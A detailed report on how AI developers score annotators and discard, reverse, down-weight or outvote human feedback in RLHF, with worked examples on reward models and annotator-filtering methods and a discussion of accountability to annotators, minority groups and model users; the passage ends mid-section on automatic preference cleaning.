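# Accountability when AI developers algorithmically discard human feedback

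## How human feedback is used, discarded and accounted for

AI developers train and test their models partly on human feedback, such as labels, preferences, ratings and corrections. Some of it comes from users, who click a thumbs-down or rewrite a chatbot's answer. Much of the rest comes from annotators whom companies pay or recruit for the purpose. Developers use software to score these people, compare their answers, and ignore some judgements, give others less weight, or even reverse them. This report uses "discarding" for all three ways of treating a judgement.

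A filter meant to remove the work of people who clicked at random can easily also remove the work of someone who read both answers carefully and disagreed with everyone else. Few people would object to discarding random clicks, but discarding careful disagreement is harder to judge. Accountability concerns whether anyone has to explain the decision to discard it, and to whom.

### From a preference to a reward model

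The simplest kind of feedback is a label, such as marking a comment as abusive or not. A rating scores a single answer, say from one to five. In a comparison the annotator picks the better of two answers, and in a ranking she orders several. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes both as comparative feedback, since the person judges one output against another. Corrections and demonstrations take more work. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes correcting, which means improving a flawed attempt, from demonstrating, which means supplying a good example from scratch.

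Comparisons matter most for chatbots, because software can check a sum but not whether a story is engaging. Developers record each comparison as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the person preferred. They use these pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects preference pairs and uses them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, it adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the main method for the part concerned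 with style and taste.

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is P = σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any probability.

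In training, the developer knows which answers people chose and has to find scores that fit those choices. For each pair, the software computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. It adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. If many people have judged a single pair and a share p of them prefer A, the best-fitting gap (A's score minus the other answer's) satisfies σ(gap) = p, so the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

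The formula gives each answer one score for everyone, rather than a separate score for each person. If three people in ten sincerely prefer B, the data look the same as if everyone preferred A but some of them often chose B by mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this kind of training can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other that nobody openly chose. So the formula merges some opinions before any filter runs.

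### Five ways to discard a judgement

Suppose a user asks how to turn down a family invitation. Answer A recommends a short, direct refusal, and answer B recommends an apology and a reason. Five annotators compare them; four prefer A, and the fifth, Ruth, prefers B. If all five judgements count equally, p is 0.8 and the best-fitting gap is ln 4, or 1.39 points in A's favour. The developer can discard Ruth's judgement in five ways.

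| Way of discarding | What the software does | Votes for A and B | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (None) | Counts Ruth's vote in full | 4 and 1 | 1.39 |
| Remove the person | Deletes everything Ruth ever judged | 4 and 0 | Grows without limit |
| Delete the judgement | Deletes this vote and keeps her others | 4 and 0 | Grows without limit |
| Reverse it | Records that Ruth preferred A | 5 and 0 | Grows without limit |
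| Down-weight it | Counts her as a quarter of a vote | 4 and 0.25 | 2.77 |
| Outvote it | Stores only the majority's choice | 1 and 0 | Grows without limit |

When every remaining vote favours A, a wider gap between the two scores always fits the votes slightly better, so the formula sets no upper limit on the gap. In practice, training stops, usually after one pass through the data according to Lambert, and the same network must also score thousands of other pairs, both of which limit the gap. But the discarded votes were the reward model's only evidence on this pair that some people want the apology.

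Four of the five ways look similar in the table but differ in other respects. An annotator filter that removes Ruth also removes the hundreds of judgements on which she agreed with everybody, while a judgement filter keeps them. Reversing a judgement changes the result more than deleting it. If three people vote for A and two for B, deleting one B vote moves the gap from 0.41 to 1.10, and reversing it moves the gap to 1.39. Reversal also leaves a false record of what a person thinks. Outvoting is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has marked Ruth as wrong and her answer may survive in the raw files. It is a form of aggregation, which combines several people's judgements into one label or score. Strength of feeling can be lost in the same way. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often reduce rankings to a chosen and a rejected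 answer, so "much better" and "slightly better" are recorded identically.

### Why developers have to filter

Keeping all the feedback would also be unfair to Ruth, because spam would dilute her opinion along with everyone else's. Suppose one in five annotators is a spammer who always clicks the left-hand answer, and the software randomizes which answer appears on the left. Half of the spam votes then go to A. If 80% of the honest annotators prefer A, the overall share choosing A drops to 74% and the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

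People who give honest feedback also make mistakes. They hurry, misread or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, reward a confident answer that is wrong. Others cheat, and Futurism reported that a spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, said some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. A few people may also deliberately submit false feedback to change how a model behaves, which developers call poisoning.

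Sincere dissent looks much like carelessness in the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 preference pairs, each with four annotators, and found that preferences diverged on about 39% of them, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The figure includes disagreement from any cause, but a rule that treated disagreement as error would discard a lot of feedback.

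Developers have some choice about how strictly they filter annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two projects from 2022. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic did not screen for agreement and banned only a small number of people for very poor work, hoping that variety would be worth as much as careful checking. Spam and fraud explain why both companies filtered annotators, but not why OpenAI looked for 75% agreement with its researchers.

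### One judgement's journey

Ruth probably works through a labelling vendor, which recruits annotators and sells their work, rather than directly for the company whose model she is training. According to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers, and its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counts at least 30 such intermediaries behind five large technology companies.

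The vendor is the first party that can discard Ruth's judgement, by rejecting her task or suspending her. When NVIDIA, the chipmaker, had a dataset made for *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews and some automated checks before handing it over. Ruth will notice a suspension because her work stops, and she may notice a rejection because pay on crowdwork platforms can depend on the client's approval. The reason is harder to find out. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from a US union and its partners, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Only 14% of respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended. A small union survey can't give a national rate, but individual accounts are consistent with its findings. One former Outlier worker told CWA that their three-month suspension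 ended when a friendly manager stepped in, and concluded that an automated flag had been the only cause.

The developer may know little about this stage. If a vendor delivers only approved work, the developer can't tell how much was rejected unless the contract entitles it to the figures. It also may not know how the vendor influenced the judgements it does receive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later NVIDIA dataset with over 6,400 annotators, some managed by Scale AI and some by a second vendor, Translated. Scale AI's annotators gave mostly strong preferences, while Translated's gave mostly mild ones. The NVIDIA team could only guess why. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give strong preferences, or the prompts that Translated handled may have been easier.

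The developer then filters again. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people scored each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. NVIDIA kept the three closest scores and averaged them. It deleted the item if those three differed by more than two points, or if any annotator had declared both answers invalid, so one person could cause the scores of four others to be discarded. Ruth, who disagreed with the other four annotators, would probably have had her score dropped here, and wouldn't have known unless NVIDIA or Scale AI told her.

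Outsiders can read NVIDIA's rule because the company published it, but they often can't read the rules for the big commercial models. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 even to name the annotation services they use. Annotators, in turn, sometimes don't know which developer they are working for. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a Mercor worker, Katya, whose managers referred only to "the client" and whose finished tasks went to other workers for review. A complaint therefore tends to go to the vendor. For one NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) directs workers' concerns to the support team of Remotasks, a Scale AI platform. That team may be able to fix a pay dispute, but it is poorly placed to justify a rule that NVIDIA applied after the work was delivered.

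### Who owes an account, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of "accountable" as a compliment meaning open or well-behaved. Bovens was writing about public authorities in Europe, so for a private company, something such as a law, a contract or a promise must first create the obligation. The parts of the definition otherwise carry over well. In Ruth's case, the actor is the company that discarded her judgement, and its account would give the rule, the threshold and the reason. The forum could be a court, a regulator or an independent reviewer, and the consequences could range from a fine to an order to put the judgement back.

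Publishing a filtering rule is useful, but it does not meet this definition. Bovens holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what is disclosed. Consulting a varied panel before training begins does not meet the definition either, because an account concerns what the actor has already done.

It can be hard to tell whether the developer or its vendor is the accountable actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. One remedy he describes is to hold the organisation as a whole to account, without first finding the individual responsible. That suits a developer, which sets the standard for acceptable work and decides what enters training. The developer should answer for its own filters and for those it orders from a vendor, and the vendor should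 answer for suspensions it decides on alone. In practice, this division is contested. Silva notes that when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employers and pointed to the vendors.

The justification the company needs for discarding Ruth's feedback depends on why it asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. If they merely extend the researchers' own judgement to more cases, the researchers may overrule them freely. If they provide evidence, about a fact or about what a community finds offensive, the developer needs grounds for thinking that a particular answer is bad evidence. If they have authority as representatives of the population, disagreeing with the researchers or with each other is no reason to remove them. Coyne worries that a developer will publicly claim to give annotators one of the last two roles while filtering as if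 only its own opinion counted, and so appear to share responsibility that it has kept. Checking for this mismatch seems the right way to start questioning a discard, before arguing over thresholds.

Ruth, the annotator, may lose pay or future work, and needs an explanation of what happened in her own case. Platforms say they reveal little to keep out scammers. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rejected that reason in her interview with CWA: "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood." Publishing the exact tests would help cheats pass them, but that is a weaker reason for not telling a worker which task failed. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that non-disclosure agreements also routinely keep data workers from seeking recourse.

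The second claimant is the group whose view is discarded. If one person in five prefers the apology, and most of them come from the same region or religion, majority voting can erase their preference on every such pair. No member of the group would see this happen, because the pattern shows only in the totals. They need an account of how often a rule discards their judgements compared with other people's, and a forum with access to the data.

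The third group is the people who use the model. They are affected by its answers and have reason to want both spam removed and dissent preserved. They want to know whether the filter matches what the developer has told people about the feedback used to train the model.

Satisfying one claimant can leave another with nothing. An annotator who is paid in full for an outvoted judgement loses no money, but her group still has less say in the result. If software mistakenly suspends an annotator whose opinions are ordinary, the loss is almost entirely hers. The claims can also conflict, because counting discards by group requires knowing each annotator's group, and an annotator may not want to tell a vendor her religion.

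## How annotators are scored and removed

An annotator filter scores each person's work and removes anyone whose score doesn't meet a cut-off. The developer has to choose the score and the cut-off, and there is no standard method for doing so. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a team that doubts its data must decide which metric to use, where to set the threshold, and whether to drop all of a person's work or all answers to a doubtful item. Coyne notes that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

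The filters differ mainly in what they compare the annotator with.

| Filter | What the software looks at | What it treats as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Answers to planted test items | The developer's answer |
| Timing and clicks | Speed, repetition, whether a video played | Nothing (it tests effort) |
| AI-text detectors | Written comments and corrections | Nothing (it tests who wrote them) |
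| Average agreement, Cohen's kappa | Everyone's answers to shared items | Other annotators' answers |
| Dawid–Skene | Everyone's answers to shared items | One hidden right answer per item |
| MACE | Everyone's answers to shared items | One hidden right answer, which anyone who tries will give |
| CrowdTruth | Everyone's answers to shared items | The consensus, with less weight where people split |

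### Gold questions and attention checks

The software mixes gold questions into the ordinary work, and the annotator's score is the share she gets right. An attention check is an easy gold question that anyone who read the item should pass. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether AI judges favour their own answers, used answers written to deserve low ratings as attention checks. The study removed annotators who repeatedly failed these checks and had other people redo their work.

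Harder tests need a more forgiving pass mark. In *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026), annotators picked out photographs with matching hairstyles, and one query in ten was a hidden test. They qualified if they found enough of the right pictures without too many wrong ones, or if they kept a combined error score at six or below. The researchers wanted to catch poor work without requiring an exact match to their own answers.

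A short test also gives a noisy score. An honest annotator who gets 90% of two-choice gold questions right has only a 59% chance of getting five out of five, so a rule that allows no mistakes would remove about four in ten such annotators. If the developer allows one mistake, 92% of them pass, but the share of random clickers who pass rises from 3% to 19%. More gold questions would separate the two groups better, but each one costs money and produces no new training data.

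A gold question with a factual answer can catch an annotator's mistake, such as missing a chatbot's claim that Paris is in Germany. But when the question is whether a joke is harmful, the score measures whether the annotator shares the developer's opinion. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers worked in much the same way. A developer may want annotators who agree with it, but a low score on such questions is not evidence that an annotator is spamming.

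### Timing, clicks and repeated answers

An annotator's behavior can reveal carelessness regardless of the answers they choose. The software used for *PhyGround* (2026), a test of how well AI-generated videos obey physics, counted how often each annotator pressed play. A count of zero would show that the annotator had rated the videos without watching them.

Speed is weaker evidence because people can do good work quickly, as *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) points out. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There*, set a minimum of five seconds per task, which few people would object to. *SLVMEval* (2026), which compares long videos, instead flagged people who were consistently among the fastest tenth, though every workforce has a fastest tenth, however careful it is. The SLVMEval team also looked for people who kept contradicting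 near-unanimous answers, and it reviewed by hand the workers who showed several warning signs. It eventually excluded 227. PhyGround's filter also required several abnormal signals at once, and it still cut the number of annotators from 459 to 352.

Repetition is another common signal. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes a filter that removed anyone who gave the same response on more than 80% of tasks. This catches people who give the same answer regardless of the item. It would also remove an annotator who labeled all 100 of her chats correctly if 85 of them were safe, so the limit has to account for how many items share the same correct answer.

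For questions of taste, a developer can check how consistently an annotator rates the same item. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected ratings of how attractive images are, showed people some images twice and measured each person's average gap between the two ratings. It flagged annotators whose gap was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. Someone who always clicks "3" would have no gap, so it also flagged people who used a single rating unusually often. Together the checks removed 16 of 145 annotators, none for disagreeing with other people.

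But self-consistency isn't a neutral test either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. A strict consistency cutoff would therefore remove typical annotators as well as careless ones.

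Filtering annotators for consistency would also change the answers. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers tend to be more permissive. Part of the pattern could instead arise because a person who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters for consistency may unintentionally build a stricter model. It is still unclear whether such filtering improves reward models.

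### Detecting answers written by AI

A detector of AI-written text scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a comment or correction, and the developer picks a cut-off score. This only works when annotators write something. The Mercor contractors who used AI to rate AI outputs may have submitted only clicks, which look the same whether a person or an AI chose the rating.

When most annotators are honest, even a fairly accurate detector of AI-written text will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 AI-written comments and 45 human ones, so a third of the flags are wrong. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the judgement was the annotator's own. She may have compared the two answers carefully and then asked a chatbot to tidy up her English. If the developer wants her judgement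 rather than her prose, asking her to explain her choice would be better than removing her.

### Agreement and chance

When there is no answer key, the obvious way to score annotators is to compare their labels with each other's. Suppose Ruth and Tom each label the same 100 chats as safe or unsafe, and the majority of annotators calls 20 of them unsafe. Ruth reads carefully but has a stricter standard, so she flags those 20 and 25 more. Tom clicks "safe" every time without reading. Ruth agrees with the majority on 75 chats and Tom on 80, so Tom gets the higher score.

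Tom agrees with the majority on 80 chats and Ruth on 75. A developer who removes everyone below 78 keeps Tom and loses Ruth.

Raw agreement fails here because most of the chats have the same label. Tom gets 80 matches from a habit that requires no reading at all, while Ruth finds every chat that the majority considers unsafe and pays for each extra flag. Cohen's kappa corrects for such habits:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

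Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if both sides kept their overall proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" but assigned the labels at random. Tom says "safe" 100% of the time and the majority 80%, so p_e = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. His observed agreement is also 0.8, so his kappa is 0. Ruth says "safe" 55% of the time, so p_e = 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53. Her kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. Kappa ranks Ruth above Tom, the reverse of their order by observed agreement, because her answers depend on what is in the chat and his don't.

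Kappa still counts Ruth's 25 extra flags as errors, though, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove her along with Tom. When one label is very common, kappa can also be low despite high agreement. If the majority flags one chat in 100 and a third annotator flags a different one, they agree on 98 chats, but her kappa is slightly below zero. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) found the same weakness in real data. On a task of choosing the right meaning of a word, where nearly everyone answered correctly, annotators' average kappa correlated at only 0.13 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.81 for raw agreement.

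### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

A developer that knew the right answers could easily find the bad annotators, and vice versa. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the right answers and the observers' error rates together. They were writing about patient records, in which several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true response.

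For safe and unsafe chats, the method gives each annotator two numbers. Her sensitivity, α, is the probability that she flags a chat that is truly unsafe, and her specificity, β, is the probability that she passes one that is truly safe. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out the steps for this two-label case:

1. For each chat, take the share of annotators who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it is unsafe.
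2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and work out every annotator's α and β, along with the overall share of unsafe chats.
3. Recalculate each chat's probability. Start from the overall odds that a chat is unsafe, multiply by α/(1 − β) for each annotator who flagged it, and multiply by (1 − α)/β for each who didn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If the current guess is the majority's labels, Tom's α is 0 and his β is 1, because he never flags anything. His votes therefore don't change the odds that a chat is unsafe. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues count it in the method's favour that a spammer who ignores the items does no harm, so the developer needn't remove him. Ruth's α is 1 and her β is 55/80, or about 0.69, so when she flags a chat, the odds that it is unsafe rise by a factor of 3.2. Her flag counts for much less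 than one from someone who flagged only the majority's 20.

Developers who do want to remove people can use Raykar and Yu's spammer score, S = (α + β − 1)². It is 0 for Tom, about 0.47 for Ruth and 1 for a perfect annotator. (Ruth's score matches her kappa only by coincidence.) Because the score is squared, someone who gives the opposite answer every time (α = β = 0) also scores 1. The method keeps this person and in effect flips her labels. That is sensible if she misread the scale, but on a question of taste it would turn a consistent dissenter's opinion into its opposite.

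The method relies mainly on the assumptions that each item has one right answer and that, given that answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption holds if a third of the annotators share Ruth's standard. The method cannot record that a chat is unsafe by one reasonable standard and safe by another, and it treats these annotators' shared view as separate mistakes that happen to coincide.

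Later models let some items be harder than others. In the simplest one, an annotator with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A wrong answer to a hard item then counts against her less. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted several such models to six datasets with known answers. On most of them, the models' estimates of ability and difficulty made without the answers were close to those made with them. This result is useful to a developer with a hard factual task, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because "difficult" still means that people often miss the one correct answer.

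### MACE and CrowdTruth

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model designed with spam in mind. Each annotator has a competence, θ, which is the probability that she is really doing the task on a given item. When she is, she gives the true answer. When she isn't, she picks from a fixed mix of answers, her spamming strategy ζ, without regard to the item. The probability that she gives answer a when the truth is t is therefore:

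P(a | t) = θ · [a = t] + (1 − θ) · ζ(a)

The bracket is 1 if her answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Given only the answers, the software searches for the true labels, competences and strategies that make those answers most probable. It returns a best label for each item and a θ for each person. Hovy and colleagues assume that an annotator who tries is always right. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they chose the assumption to keep the model simple enough to fit.

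That simplification misrepresents people who sincerely disagree. If the majority's labels are the truth, the best fit for Tom is θ = 0 and a strategy of always clicking "safe", which is what he does. For Ruth, it is θ ≈ 0.69 and a strategy of always clicking "unsafe". Because the formula allows no other way to differ from the truth, MACE represents Ruth, who is careful but has a strict standard, as someone who stops paying attention on 31% of the chats and clicks "unsafe" each time.

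In its original use, MACE weights annotators differently instead of removing them, which Hovy and colleagues present as an advantage. Similar weights are now used in preference training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator in two preference datasets and used the scores when training the model. In HelpSteer2, which a small team of annotators produced, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The paper treats this spread as a difference in quality, but in preference data the same spread could appear if some equally careful annotators had less common tastes.

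CrowdTruth came from researchers who thought disagreement was worth keeping. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, argue that an ambiguous item shouldn't count against the people who labelled it, and that a careless person shouldn't make a clear item look ambiguous. Their worker quality score is a product:

WQS = WUA × WWA

The software turns each person's answer into a list of ones and zeros and compares lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical choices and 0 for choices with nothing in common. Worker–unit agreement (WUA) compares a person's answers with everyone else's combined answers. Worker–worker agreement (WWA) compares them with each other annotator's answers and averages the results. Both scores give more weight to items on which people agree, and WWA also gives more weight to high-scoring annotators. Because these scores depend on each other, the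 software starts them at 1 and recalculates until they stop changing.

*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 people labelling one item, 19 of whom choose A. In the first round of calculation, the item gets a clarity weight of 0.90, and the one person who chose B scores 0 for agreement with the combined answers and 0 for agreement with individuals. If the 20 had split evenly, the weight would have been 0.47, and everyone would have scored 0.67 against the combined answers and 0.47 against individuals. CrowdTruth therefore reduces the penalty for disagreement when the crowd is evenly split, but gives a person with a rare view the lowest possible score on the items that count most.

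### What these filters remove in practice

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores distinguish spammers from dissenters. They needed data that still contained the spammers' answers, which researchers seldom keep, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable.

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations with a chatbot. Its 123 annotators each rated all 350 for safety on a three-point scale, and its creators had marked 19 of the annotators as spam. The other dataset is a survey in which 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each answered all 16 questions about their experience of the work, on a seven-point scale. Its creators had marked 40 of the workers as spam.

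The researchers scored all annotators with MACE, CrowdTruth's worker quality score and average pairwise kappa, and added a random score for comparison. They then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time. After each removal, they checked how many annotators the filter had classified correctly, how varied the remaining answers were, and how far the average answer to each item had moved from the honest annotators' average.

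A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the annotators in DICES-350 and 81% of those in the survey, because most annotators aren't spammers. No method beat that accuracy on the survey. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon fell below it, and also reduced the variety of answers fastest, even though its designers meant it to preserve disagreement.

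On the survey, removing up to 5% of annotators by these methods barely changed the error in the average answers, but removing more increased it. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth's error rose much faster than the other methods'. Every method eventually moved the data further from what the honest annotators thought. Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators.

The advice limits the damage but leaves most of the spam in place. Five per cent of the annotators in DICES-350 is six people, so even a perfect choice would miss 13 of the 19 spammers. In the survey, five per cent is ten people, which would leave at least 30 of the 40 spammers. A developer with that much spam needs another kind of evidence, and the researchers suggest adding timing data, workers' past approval rates and test questions with verifiable answers.

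The filters did badly partly because spammers don't behave as the methods' designers expected. The researchers measured the entropy of each person's answers, which is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses every answer equally often. Most spammers had entropy similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out had unusually low entropy, so their answers were more repetitive and less random than those of honest annotators.

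To check this, the researchers added artificial spammers to the data. When the spammers clicked at random, MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa all detected them fairly well. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, only MACE detected them on DICES-350, and no method did on the survey. Answers to most survey questions clustered around the same middle value, so MACE gave a high competence score to anyone who always chose it. Kappa's failure on DICES-350 is harder to explain, because a constant answer scores exactly zero against anyone whose answers vary. The researchers attribute it to the high agreement that the most common answer gets. Another possible reason is that kappa's formula becomes 0/0 when two people both give the same constant answer, so the software has to follow some convention.

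This evidence comes from only two datasets, and some of the spam labels, which were based on manual checks, attention tests and other evidence, may be wrong. The survey is also an extreme case, because only the workers know how they find the work. But rating whether a chatbot's reply is safe is a routine task in AI development, and the filters were useful on that task only when applied sparingly.

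### Choosing a cut-off by the agreement it produces

Annotator scores have no natural cutoff, so developers often measure how much the remaining annotators agree and tighten the filter until the level of agreement looks acceptable. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

If three people find a joke harmless and two find it offensive, four of the ten possible pairs agree. Removing one of the two who find it offensive leaves three of six pairs in agreement, and removing the other leaves all three remaining pairs in agreement. Agreement rises from 40% to 100% without any new information about the joke. Hovy and colleagues warn that removing the annotator with the lowest agreement always improves the overall figure, regardless of the quality of that person's work, and that there is no natural stopping point before only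 one annotator is left.

An early example is Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, who asked Dutch newspaper subscribers how biased individual articles were. They had no gold questions, so they built a reliability score out of an optional comment box:

score = (t + 1)² / N

N is the number of articles an annotator rated, and t is the number of meaningful comments they wrote about whom an article favoured or opposed. The researchers then set the cut-off according to the alpha that each possible value would produce. Alpha rose from 0.142 to 0.180 after this and several other cleaning steps.

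The score doesn't measure agreement, which is a strength, but the questionnaire asked for a comment only if the reader found the article biased. Someone who carefully read ten articles and found them all fair would write nothing and score 0.1, the same as someone who made no effort. Over half of all the ratings were "non-partisan", so this was not an unusual opinion. Choosing a cut-off for its effect on alpha can't reveal the problem, because alpha would also rise if the filter removed sincere readers who saw less bias than others did. Yeh and colleagues released the raw survey data, so other researchers can try a different rule.

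Researchers still remove annotators for disagreeing with others. Yu and colleagues had five people guess from each tweet how long its author would stay in a city. For each batch of tweets, they calculated everyone's MACE competence, discarded all the work of the person with the lowest score, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 annotations. They say that even humans find the task difficult, and that they wanted a varied crowd because age and education affect how people interpret duration. Removing people until the rest agree is poorly suited to keeping that variety. The virtual try-on filter similarly removed people who disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time, along with those who failed its other checks, and cut 1.15 million annotations to 480,000. After a further step that dropped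 low-agreement questionnaires, average alpha had risen from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of that rise may reflect the removal of real spam, but filtering out disagreement would have raised alpha even if there had been no spam.

Developers can choose the cut-off using evidence that the filter didn't use, such as whether annotators below it also fail gold questions, contradict themselves on repeated items or rate videos they never played. If they don't, a rise in alpha, the measure of agreement between annotators, doesn't justify removing them.

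### When there is one right answer

On factual tasks, the same methods have a good record. Hovy and colleagues compared MACE with majority voting on a task where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Majority voting got 90% of the answers right and MACE got 93%. When annotators judged the order of two events, majority voting got 93% right and MACE got 94%. The gains are small because most annotators on these tasks were already competent.

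The gains over majority voting are larger where the crowd is less reliable. Paun and colleagues used data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide whether a phrase refers to something the text has already mentioned. Majority voting was right 88% of the time, MACE 93% and Dawid–Skene 94%. Some players had admitted to spamming, so the researchers had unusually good evidence of which players were spammers. The spammers almost always chose the most common answer, and their median accuracy was 55%, against 89% for a group of established players. MACE gave one typical spammer a competence of 0 and one typical established player 0.92.

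These results are a good argument for scoring annotators. Majority voting gives a spammer's label the same weight as an expert's, and Raykar and Yu add that the developer has to pay for the spam. Scoring can also help an honest minority. If two experts recognise a rare error and three careless annotators miss it, a majority vote will be wrong, but a model that weights annotators by their estimated reliability can output the experts' label.

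These methods work when a question has a right answer, because careful people will tend to agree on it. On a question of taste, careful people may disagree, so low agreement isn't evidence of carelessness. Many chatbot tasks include both kinds of question, such as whether an answer gets a date wrong and whether its tone is kind. A developer could score annotators on the dates without penalizing their opinions about tone. Passing the factual part wouldn't prove that an annotator took every other question seriously, but it would give the developer a reason to keep an unusual opinion.

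## How single judgements are deleted, reversed or outvoted

A judgement filter checks each judgement separately, regardless of who gave it. Ruth could pass every gold question and still lose her vote on the family invitation, because the software compares her choice with the one a model would have made. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 automatic methods of cleaning preference pairs on their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. The methods differ in how they decide which recorded choices are unreliable.

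| Filter | What the software computes | When it flags a judgement | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | A grade from 1 to 10 for each answer | The rejected answer gets the higher grade | Deleted or reversed |
| Reward gap | The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's | The gap is among the smallest 10–40% | Deleted or reversed |
| Committee | Which answer each of six reward models scores higher | Most of the six, or all of them, favour the rejected answer | Deleted or reversed |
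| Heuristic scores | How complex or unusual the prompt is, or how well it predicts the answer | The score is low, or outside a set range | Deleted, or reversed in one version |

Yeh and Li used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as the judge and instructed it to consider helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail, among other things. If it gives Ruth's choice a 7 and the other answer an 8, the filter treats her judgement as wrong. Checking Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 choices by crowdworkers, cost around $350, far less than asking people again would.

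The reward gap needs no outside judge:

gap = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

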